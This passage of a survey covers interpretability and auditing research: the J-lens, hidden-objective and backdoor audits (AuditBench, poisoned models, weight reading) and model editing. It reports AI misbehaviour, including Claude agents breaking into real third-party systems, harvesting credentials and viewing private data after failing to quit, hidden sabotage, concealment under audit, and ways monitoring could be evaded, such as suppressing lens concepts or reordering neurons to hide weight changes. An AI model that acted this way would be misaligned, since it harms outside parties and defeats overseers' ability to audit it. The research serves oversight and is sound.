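Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the lens. The J-space consists of the activations formed by combining a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer.

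To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped pairs of them. They measured how strongly an activation contained each direction, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

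Swapping "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8", which suggests that the model computes the animal before the number. If the "spider" direction had contained a bit of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

A stricter test began with ordinary representations of concepts, which the researchers found without the lens. They split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately. The table gives the share of swaps that worked when the model had to name something it was thinking of, and when it had to use an unspoken intermediate step:

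| What the researchers swapped | Naming the concept | Using it in a hidden step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the representation inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The naming test counted as a success if the new concept was among the model's five most likely outputs. The test of hidden steps required the new answer to be the most likely. The J-space part made up only about 6% to 7% of the representation's variance in the first test and 10% to 15% in the second. The last row is the most convincing because most of the remainder's small effect also passed through the J-space. The researchers defined the lens by its effect on output, which could explain some of the effect on naming but not the results for hidden steps.

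A model can also use the same direction in different calculations. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent that a model gave. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. They mostly failed when the original concept was weak in the lens, which was common for number words.

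### What the lens misses

Anthropic's researchers also looked for tasks that don't use the J-space. They gave a model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language in the lens. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in every task, so an observer could not have told from seeing the word whether the model was using it for a given task.

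In another experiment, the lens did not show information that the model was using. The model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. It broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the count, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect the line breaks. The lens might also fail to show a harmful behaviour if it were as routine for a model as wrapping a line.

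Anthropic says that when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its higher-order abilities. These results support the view that the J-space is mostly for reporting information and using it flexibly.

A model also has some control over what appears in the lens's readout. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and "orange" reached the top of the readout. A concept appeared less often when models were told to ignore it than when they were told to think about it, but more often than when it was not mentioned. This imperfect suppression is reassuring for monitoring, though nobody had trained these models to evade the lens.

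The lens's readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are largely unintelligible. Each direction also represents only one token, so reading concepts that take several tokens to write requires an extension of the method. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Their improved lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the bad ones. It found intermediate steps more reliably in their tests, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example of the original lens on an open model.

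### Searching for a planted objective

All of these methods can find something in an activation. To test whether they also help people find an unknown fault, an experimenter can plant a fault and ask others to look for it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than a set of separate habits.

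Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Conversation, activations, weights and training data | All three |
| One | Conversation only | No |

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. They had access to both the model's internals and the documents that had taught it its objective. Because each of the four teams had either both advantages or neither, the experiment can't show which one mattered. Marks and colleagues later compared eight auditing techniques on the same model, this time knowing the objective, to study what each could contribute.

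Later in 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could talk to the model and inspect its features. The agent found the objective in 13% of investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%, so a single investigation evidently often missed leads that others found.

AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of having only one target by providing 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country. It tests the same investigating agent with different tools. Tools that used the target's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with a tool that only prompted the target, using a wide variety of prompts generated by other models. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't improve the agent's results, perhaps because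 the agent didn't use them enough or failed to pick out the useful part of their output. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and training the models not to confess made them harder to catch.

AuditBench suggests that when auditors can question a model well, access to its internals adds less than the first experiment seemed to show. But every behaviour AuditBench tests appears under some prompt, and a model that recognises an audit may not display such behaviours. Internal methods look most useful for models like that. Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" and "fictional" in the J-lens when models were being evaluated, and removing those representations sometimes revealed hidden malicious behaviour. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that, like the one in the 2025 experiment, was trained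 to please biased reward models. In a model disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers already knew what was wrong with these models. Without that knowledge, as in a real audit, the words would have been harder to interpret.

In January 2026, Anthropic said on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its pre-release audits could catch an "overt saboteur", a model trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. A model that hid its sabotage would be a harder test.

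### From full decomposition to root causes

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. It now focuses on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months, especially monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues more basic research into how models think and generalise.

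One reason is that written reasoning may become less reliable evidence. The other is that AI systems have already done serious things that need explaining, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of these incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator can make progress on that question without explaining the whole network.

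Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In each case, the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

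The fourth attack happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model was trying to break into a practice machine but accidentally disabled it by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times, could not, and looked for other ways to finish. It found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, used a password from a file to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed one person's private information.

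The investigators wanted to know whether the model understood that the machine was real. Only 1% of the blocks of written reasoning mentioned that it might belong to an unrelated third party, all around one point in the run. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79% of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise. The other 21% called the machine real but still treated it as part of the exercise, and none said it probably belonged to an outsider. SC Media reports that Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than the other three, because the model had tried to stop before doing any harm.

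Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security for the first three incidents and for one that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported. It also blames the models' tendency toward motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic published it before disclosing the fourth incident.

The 1% figure comes from the model's written reasoning, and the 79% and 21% come from its answers to later questions. None of these figures measures what the model's activations represented during the attack. The later answers come from new runs, and a model could give them even if something else had driven its original decisions. Anthropic can recalculate the original activations only if it kept the weights of that early version of Opus 4.6. It could then run the original transcript through them and apply a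 probe or the J-lens at the point where the model chose its target.

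## Can a model's weights, and changes to them, be read directly?

An investigator who saved a model's weights before and after a revision can subtract one set from the other to get the weight update. As Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, a network's weights and architecture together fully determine its behaviour. If two versions run with the same code and instructions, any difference in their behaviour must therefore come from the update, even if it appears only in response to a phrase that no one has tested.

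The update may also be much smaller than the model. Low-rank adapters, which SEAL uses, store the change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but two thin matrices that are 16 numbers wide (rank 16) have only 131,072 in total.

### What an update records

The single training step in the six-weight network produced the update (+0.12, +0.06, 0, 0, +0.08, 0). Training changes an input weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The first neuron's input weights changed by 0.12 and 0.06, so x₁ must have been twice x₂ in the training example. Even someone who knows the old weights and the learning rate can't tell exactly which example was used, because training on (2, 1) with a correct answer of 4 and training on (4, 2) with a correct answer of 6.5 both give exactly this update.

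Updates usually combine many steps on many examples, which mixes together the traces that individual examples leave in the weights. Some traces survive, and in 2022 Haim and colleagues reconstructed training examples from the weights of trained networks. An update is also hard to interpret without the model's existing weights. For example, adding 0.12 to a neuron's input weight doesn't change the model's output if the neuron's output weight is zero.

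### Different weights, same behaviour

Subtraction is useful only if the same position in both lists refers to the same neuron. Swapping the two neurons of the six-weight network, which doesn't affect its outputs, changes its weights from (0.5, 1, 1, −3, 1.5, 2) to (1, −3, 0.5, 1, 2, 1.5). The difference is (0.5, −4, −0.5, 4, 0.5, −0.5), which is far larger than the update from the training step.

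A layer's 32 neurons can be arranged in 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, orders without changing what the network computes. A rank-16 adapter has the same problem, because its two thin matrices can be reordered together in about 2 × 10¹³ ways without changing their product. An investigator should therefore multiply each adapter's two matrices together before comparing adapters.

Ordinary training doesn't reorder a model's neurons, so it makes sense to subtract the weights of one version from those of the next. Two models that started from different random weights usually have their neurons in unrelated orders, so the difference between their weights is mostly noise. A system that writes its own weights could also reorder its neurons, and the resulting large difference in weights would hide a small change made at the same time.

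*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on training neural networks to learn from the weights of other networks. Some of these networks give the same prediction whatever order the other network's neurons are in. Until recently, the predictions were coarse. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues predicted a network's test accuracy from its weights, and Eilertsen and colleagues inferred training settings such as the batch size. Putterman and colleagues later inferred which kind of task an adapter had learned.

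### Asking a language model to read the numbers

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and three colleagues reported that a general-purpose language model could read weights without any special training. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked questions about them in ordinary English. They called this, together with editing and writing weights, weight-space programming. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises the main reading experiments:

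| Network | What Astra could use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four networks that play simple video games | Weights as text, no tools | Named all four games |
| Three language models with 7.2 million weights | Weights of the four middle blocks only | Named the training language in 6 of 6 attempts and listed exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text |
| Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M, one of them sycophantic | Weights only | Identified the sycophantic one in 0 of 4 attempts |
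| Three such pairs | Attention patterns on prompts that Astra wrote | Identified it in all three pairs |

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Attention patterns are activations, which depend on the input, so Astra succeeded there by choosing inputs and watching the model run. Guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight, so the result is only suggestive. It fits the earlier evidence that good questions help an investigator at least as much as access to the internals does.

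According to the software developer Matthew Honnibal, Astra read raw weights alone in only three of the experiments, and every experiment on a language model also let it run Python. Astra found the copying heads by multiplying weight matrices, a method that researchers at Anthropic had published years earlier and that Takehi's prompts didn't mention. Neel Nanda thinks Astra is surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research, rather than that it has some new sense for weights. Fazl Barez of Oxford University gave a similar explanation in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, which also reports that the networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

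### Reading the layout of a game

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the work (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*). Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each looked at the four game networks three times and named the game correctly all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so the answers had come from the arrangement of the weights and not from the prompt.

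Shuffling also showed that some models were guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks. Opus 5, released in July 2026, got 28 of 29 right across games and simple image generators, so the ability is recent.

Most of what Astra read was in the first layer. The games take place on a 10 × 10 grid, and separate inputs record whether each cell contains the player, a moving object, a reward or an obstacle. The prompt specified what each input represented. If a cell never contains a reward, its reward input is always zero, so training never changes the weights attached to it. The weights that grew form a map of where things appear. A few lines of code can turn that map into a picture in which a person can see the paddle in Breakout or the maze in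 Pac-Man.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original study, and asked Astra about each of them three times.

| Game | What Astra worked out | What it got wrong or missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whac-A-Mole, where the "do nothing" action hits the mole | Nine holes in a 3 × 3 grid, some of them dangerous; the game's name in all three runs | Thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it |
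| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | A moving target on the bottom row, moving hazards on the way, and an "up" action that does nothing | That the ship fires the hazards; called the game Frogger in all three runs |
| A shooter stuck on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire | In one run, that "up" and "down" probably fire at targets | In the other two, thought the player catches the targets; never noticed that missed shots come back round |

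The map shows where things are but not what the actions do, and Astra mostly failed to work that out too. Its best answer, given with 64% confidence, was that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player vertically, because they have strong weights even though the player never leaves the middle row. These omissions are serious because an auditor would care more about what a network does with its actions than about where it expects to find things.

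### Networks that a model wrote

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write networks from scratch, which are much easier to read. Astra's network for Breakout has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero. Many of these have values in the hundreds, so the neurons behave like on/off switches. In a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning, nearly every weight is in use, and the typical size is 0.08.

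Goworek and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into a Python program. Each model had the weights, the game's rules and source code, and Python for analysing the numbers. The researchers told them not to run the network or any of its layers. Each model finished in about six minutes or less, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. The models' explanations also agreed: the network ignores the bricks, two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

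Exact translation also worked for bad networks. Opus 4.5 had written one that scored 1 point, and the programs translated from it reproduced its mistakes. Both models could also translate Astra's network without being told that it played a game.

A system that revises itself by writing a few large weights according to a plan would therefore make changes that another model could read. Gradient descent tends to spread small changes over many weights, and nobody has translated a network trained this way as completely. The edits that Fan and colleagues studied might fall anywhere between these two cases, depending on how the model chose them.

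### Arithmetic and familiar datasets

A correct answer can also come from recognising a common type of network. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights as text, with no tools and no names for the datasets or their classes.

Opus got some calculations right. It inferred that one network had been trained for about three updates, and Ahmed had stopped it after exactly three. The network stores running averages of its activations, and by default the software keeps 90% of the old average at each update. After three updates, 0.9³, or about 73%, of the starting value remains. A stored average can therefore give a rough count of recent revisions, at least until the starting value has faded.

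Opus was much less reliable at identifying what the outputs meant. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of images in which classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus found this division in the last layer and named the dataset with 90% confidence. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes the order of the outputs but not what the network can recognise. Opus correctly grouped the outputs at their new positions, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, because it relied on its memory of the usual label order instead of working out the names from the weights.

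Other mistakes followed the same pattern. Opus answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It said a network classified animal photographs when it actually classified satellite images, with 99.57% accuracy, and it labelled an output "frog" when the output's favoured feature responded most to trees. When Ahmed shuffled the CIFAR-10 weights, Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, but its confidence fell to 45%.

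Ahmed describes the method as "local arithmetic plus dataset priors", meaning calculations on the first and last layers combined with guesses from familiar examples. He found no sign that Opus followed a computation all the way through the network. Most of his tests were single runs of one model, and he didn't test Astra. Still, such a guess, if wrong, would be hard to notice in an audit, because the calculations next to it may all be correct.

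### Looking for a poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a hidden fault without running the model, the use that matters most for debugging. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights. One model in each pair had learned from poisoned examples to write gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. They told Astra that one was poisoned and let it read both sets of weights as text, but did not let it run code. In harder tests, Astra had to identify which of two adapters for a model with 800 million weights was malicious.

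| Fault | Correct choices by Astra | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned examples mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poisoned examples in extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger (backdoor) | 13 of 32 at high reasoning effort, 17 of 32 at extra-high | 89% and 43% |

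The percentages treat the attempts as independent, which makes Astra's results look stronger than they are. The ten runs in each of the first two rows used the same models, and the 32 choices in the third row used only four adapters in different arrangements. Ten correct answers about one pair of models show that Astra is consistent, but not that it would detect another poisoned model.

Astra never found a trigger or described what a malicious model did. All ten successful runs relied on the same clue: a few rarely used tokens had trained weights in one model and apparently untouched weights in the other. Astra took these tokens to be the trigger, but they more likely came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. A poisoned model that wrote something other than gibberish might therefore leave no such clue.

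The case with poison added at the end most resembles a self-revising system, because the poisoned model is the clean one plus a small update. Astra had trouble there partly because the differences were tiny and spread across all the weights. It also couldn't run the few lines of code needed to subtract one file from the other. The instructions stated that one of the two models was bad, whereas an investigator looking at a long series of revisions would first have to decide whether anything was wrong. None of these tests measured how often Astra would flag a clean model as poisoned.

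Tools do seem to help. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) lets agents calculate with a network's weights but not run the network. The ten reading tasks include using the difference between two versions of a model to identify the concept that fine-tuning taught it. To stop agents from recalling the positions of known weights, the benchmark reorders the hidden neurons without changing the network's behaviour. GPT-6.1-sol, the best of the five models tested, scored 0.93 out of 1 on the reading tasks, and Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. These scores are averages over mostly small networks, with only one or two runs of each task.

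### Training a model to read updates

As far as outsiders can tell, none of these experiments used a model trained specifically to read weights. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained one in *Imprint Reader*. Their Reader starts as a copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, and learns to describe updates to that same model. The researchers add an update to the Reader's own weights, rather than supplying it as a list of numbers, and then ask the Reader what has changed.

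A training episode goes like this:

1. Choose one fact or habit of behaviour, with a sentence that describes it and eight questions and answers that illustrate it.
2. Train a temporary copy of Qwen3-14B on the questions and answers for 64 steps, and keep only the update.
3. Add the update to the Reader's weights and hold it fixed.
4. Ask the Reader a general question, such as what knowledge it has just acquired. The question contains no hint about the subject.
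5. Calculate how unlikely the Reader finds the correct description, and work out how to change its own weights to make that description more likely.
6. Remove the update, then change the Reader.

The quantity to minimise in step 5 is:

loss = −log p(description | question, Reader's weights + update)

The Reader doesn't receive the eight examples. Qwen's original weights can't supply the answers either, because Chen and colleagues kept only facts that the model could produce after the temporary training but not before. The addition in step 3 works because every copy of Qwen3-14B has its neurons in the same order. An update from a different model would change unrelated neurons.

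A Reader trained only on real updates might learn to invent a plausible change every time, so a quarter of the episodes are controls. In half of these, the update is zero, and the right answer is that nothing has changed. In the other half, the update is random noise, and the Reader should also report no specific fact or habit. The Reader learned both responses quickly, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often it invents a change when given a new update with no fact or habit in it.

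They tested the Reader on updates from 100 new facts and 100 new habits, generating 100 descriptions of each update. Another language model judged whether each description conveyed the whole fact or habit. At least one of the 100 descriptions was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the habits.

These figures are lower than they may sound. If every description had a 1% chance of being right, about 63% of updates would have at least one correct description among 100. For most updates, the Reader's chance per description must be well below 1%. When it succeeds, the investigator gets one correct description among as many as 99 wrong ones, and nothing marks the correct one.

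Another test gives better evidence that the Reader gets information from the update. Chen and colleagues compared the probability the Reader assigned to each correct description with the right update, with an update for a different item of the same type, and with no update. On average, the right update made each token of the description about 13% more likely than the wrong one did, which would make a 20-token description about 12 times as likely.

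The Reader may therefore be more useful for checking suspicions than for producing them. An investigator could list ten things that a revision might have taught the model and see which the Reader rates most likely. Chen and colleagues didn't test it this way, but they did use the same signal to choose which weights to edit.

### Other ways to describe a change

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models have some awareness of what they have learned and can partly describe it when asked. Two later methods train this ability. Diff Interpretation Tuning, by Goel and colleagues, trains an adapter that is attached to the changed model so that it describes its own change. Introspection adapters, by Shenoy and colleagues, do something similar for learned behaviours. Chen and colleagues say that these methods work only in narrow areas and readily make up descriptions for updates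 that contain no information. However, Chen and colleagues have a competing method, the Reader, and its results give little reason to prefer it.

Weight Oracles are language models that learn to read raw weights and leave the routine arithmetic to code. According to Ahmed, they predict the outputs of small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. These predictions might help an investigator who isn't allowed to run the network, but anyone who can run it can already see what it does on a given input.

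| Method | What the investigator needs | What it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtracting the weights | Both versions, with neurons in the same order | An exact list of changes, without an explanation |
| Classifying adapters (Putterman and colleagues) | The adapter and many labelled examples | The kind of task it learned |
| Asking the changed model, with or without a trained adapter (Betley, Goel, Shenoy and their colleagues) | The ability to run the changed model | Its description of what it learned |
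| Imprint Reader (Chen and colleagues) | The update and a Reader trained for that base model | Many descriptions, mostly wrong |
| General model reading weights as text (Goworek and colleagues) | Both sets of weights | A choice of the more suspicious model |

No one has compared all of these on the same updates. The test updates were also easier than many real ones, since each update in Chen and colleagues' tests contained a single lesson. A real update may teach a hundred things at once, including one that is harmful.

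If an update taught a model to conceal something, the model may also conceal it when asked to describe itself. Training models not to confess made them harder to catch in AuditBench. The Imprint Reader is a separate model, but it runs with the update added to its weights, so an update that encourages concealment could affect its answer too. Chen and colleagues probably didn't test this, because they screened their list of habits for safety before training. A program that subtracts one version's weights from the other's, or a model that reads the numbers as text, avoids the problem because it doesn't run the update.

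## Can a fault be edited out of the weights without damaging the rest?

The repair to the six-weight network corrected the answer for (4, 1) but made the answer for (6, 1) worse. Model editing aims to correct one behaviour without affecting others, by making a small, lasting change to the weights. The effect of steering, in contrast, ends when the engineer stops applying it. Most research on model editing has focused on facts, such as which city a building is in, because it is easy to check whether a model gives the new answer.

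### A layer as a memory

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and many later methods build on it. They first used a form of activation patching to look for where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. They then restored one hidden state to its noise-free value.

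Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLP blocks contributed much more to this effect than attention did.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers work like a memory. Each block computes its neurons' activations, which form a key, k. It multiplies the key by a matrix, W, to get a value, v = Wk, and adds that value to the hidden state. On this account, the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that carries facts about the building, including its location.

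To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings, and average the activations at the last token of the name.
2. Find the new value. Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was.
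3. Change W so that the key retrieves the new value.

### The cheapest edit

Let k₁ be the key, v₁ its new value and Δ the change to the matrix. The edit has to satisfy (W + Δ)k₁ = v₁, which means:

Δk₁ = r, where r = v₁ − Wk₁

Here r is the gap between the new value and the old one. Many different matrices satisfy this condition. ROME assumes that W already fits the stored values as well as it can, so it picks the Δ that moves the values of other keys least. It measures this by the total squared movement over a large sample of text:

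minimise the sum of |Δk|² over all keys k in the sample

Let C be the sum of kkᵀ over the same keys. C is a covariance matrix (without the usual subtraction of the average), and it records how heavily the keys use each direction. The quantity to minimise is then the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. Setting its derivative to zero, subject to the condition on k₁, makes every row of Δ proportional to C⁻¹k₁. The condition Δk₁ = r then fixes the scale:

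Δ = r(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

This is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. The value of any other key, k₂, moves by:

Δk₂ = r × (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix, and the fraction is the dot product of the two keys divided by the squared length of k₁. Suppose W is also the identity matrix, so every key retrieves itself. The edit should make k₁ = (1, 0) retrieve (1, 2), so r = (0, 2). A second key, k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), has a dot product of 0.6 with k₁, so the edit changes what it retrieves by 0.6r = (0, 1.2), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 2). A third key, k₃ = (0, 1), is at right angles to k₁, so it still retrieves (0, 1).

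### Protecting the other keys

Now suppose that the sample contains k₂ ten times and the other two keys once each. ROME's formula then changes the output for k₂ by only 0.08 of the edit. But the interference shifts to the less frequent k₃, whose output did not change before and now moves by 0.65 of the edit in the opposite direction.

MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, edits thousands of facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that it pursues the same two goals as ROME but no longer insists on an exact result for the new facts. It minimises:

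|(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁|² + β|(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀|²

K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and new values for the edits, and K₀ and V₀ contain the keys and values to preserve. A larger β protects the old facts more but leaves the edits less complete. With β = 1 and the sample above, the value for k₁ moves only 40% of the way to its new value.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, restricts edits to the null space of the preserved keys, meaning the directions they don't use. The only direction at right angles to k₂ is (0.8, −0.6). An edit along it doesn't move k₂ at all, but it moves k₃ even further than before:

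| Key | Times in the sample | C set to the identity | ROME with C from the sample | Null-space edit that preserves k₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k₁ (edited) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k₂ | 10 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0 |
| k₃ | 1 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.75 |

The numbers are shares of the intended edit. If the output for k₃ must also stay the same, no edit is possible, because k₂ and k₃ together span both dimensions. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but it also stores far more than two facts. Few of its directions are completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats the nearly unused ones as free, which allows some interference.

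### Four tests of an edit

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, judge edits by four criteria. Each is the share of test questions on which the edited model behaves as it should:

| Criterion | What should happen | Example after moving the Space Needle to Paris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | The model gives the new answer to the edited prompt | "The Space Needle is in the city of" gets "Paris" |
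| Generalisation | It gives the new answer to rewordings | "Where would I go to see the Space Needle?" gets "Paris" |
| Locality | It answers unrelated questions as before | Pike Place Market is still in Seattle |
| Portability | It draws the consequences | The Space Needle is now in France |

Portability is usually the hardest to achieve. MEMIT, for example, needs separate edits for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Locality is the easiest to achieve by accident, because an edit that does nothing has perfect locality.

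Many papers count an edit as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Suppose an edit is meant to change an answer from Seattle to Paris. A model that gives Paris a probability of 2%, Seattle 1% and Tacoma 40% would pass, although it would output "Tacoma". In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this scoring overestimates performance, and they accept an edit only if the new answer is the most likely one.

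*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated AlphaEdit's original experiments with the looser scoring. Its 2,000 deliberately false edits to Llama 3 8B succeeded on 99% of the original prompts and 93% of the rewordings. On facts about similar subjects, which the edits should have left alone, the score fell from 89 to 69. The null-space guarantee covers the keys in AlphaEdit's sample, and many of the neighbouring facts evidently fell outside that sample.

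### Where to edit

Meng and colleagues treated ROME's success as evidence that they had found where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Hase and colleagues questioned this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), where they found that the tracing results didn't predict which layer was best to edit.

In the six-weight network, the excess on (4, 1) came through the first neuron, but the engineer corrected the answer by changing the second neuron's output weight. An edit in one place can cancel an error that arises in another, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact is stored where the edit was made, or that no other place would have worked better.

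Some recent methods choose where to edit by predicting what the edit will do. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to choose layers for each fact and another to write the updates. The first is rewarded when editing only its chosen layers works better than editing all the candidate layers. On average, this improved an earlier method by 8.48% while changing half as many layers per edit. The result suggests that the best layer varies from one edit to the next, but it doesn't establish that each fact is stored in the layers the network chooses.

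Predicting the effect also helped when the fault was a passage the model had memorised. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for the word in the passage where a given amount of change to the weights should suppress it most. The method then alters what a few neurons contribute to the output and repeats the search on the edited model. It was tested on 634 passages in OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, with at most five neuron updates per passage. Afterwards, the model still reproduced 24% of the passages in at least one of 21 attempts. The closest earlier method left 32% and used about 75 times as many updates. An engineer who tried each passage only once could easily have missed some of the remaining 24%.

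### Large relative changes in weak directions

Ren and colleagues propose a reason why even a well-placed edit might do wide damage. They collected hidden states from n prompts and found the directions along which those states vary, from the strongest to the weakest. Each direction has a singular value, σ, and the typical size of the hidden state along it is σ/√n. If an edit moves the hidden state by c along that direction, the relative change is:

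R = √n × |c| / σ

Their measurements for layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with n = 100,000, give a numerical example. Suppose an edit moves the hidden state by 0.001 along the strongest direction and by the same amount along the weakest:

| Direction | σ | Typical size | Relative change, R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest | 4,922 | 15.6 | 0.00006 |
| Weakest | 0.0000385 | 0.00000012 | About 8,200 |

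A movement that is negligible along the first direction is thousands of times the normal size along the second. If successive edits all push the same way, R grows in proportion to their number, so a thousand edits make it a thousand times larger. If the pushes were random and independent, they would partly cancel, and a thousand edits would make R about 32 times larger.

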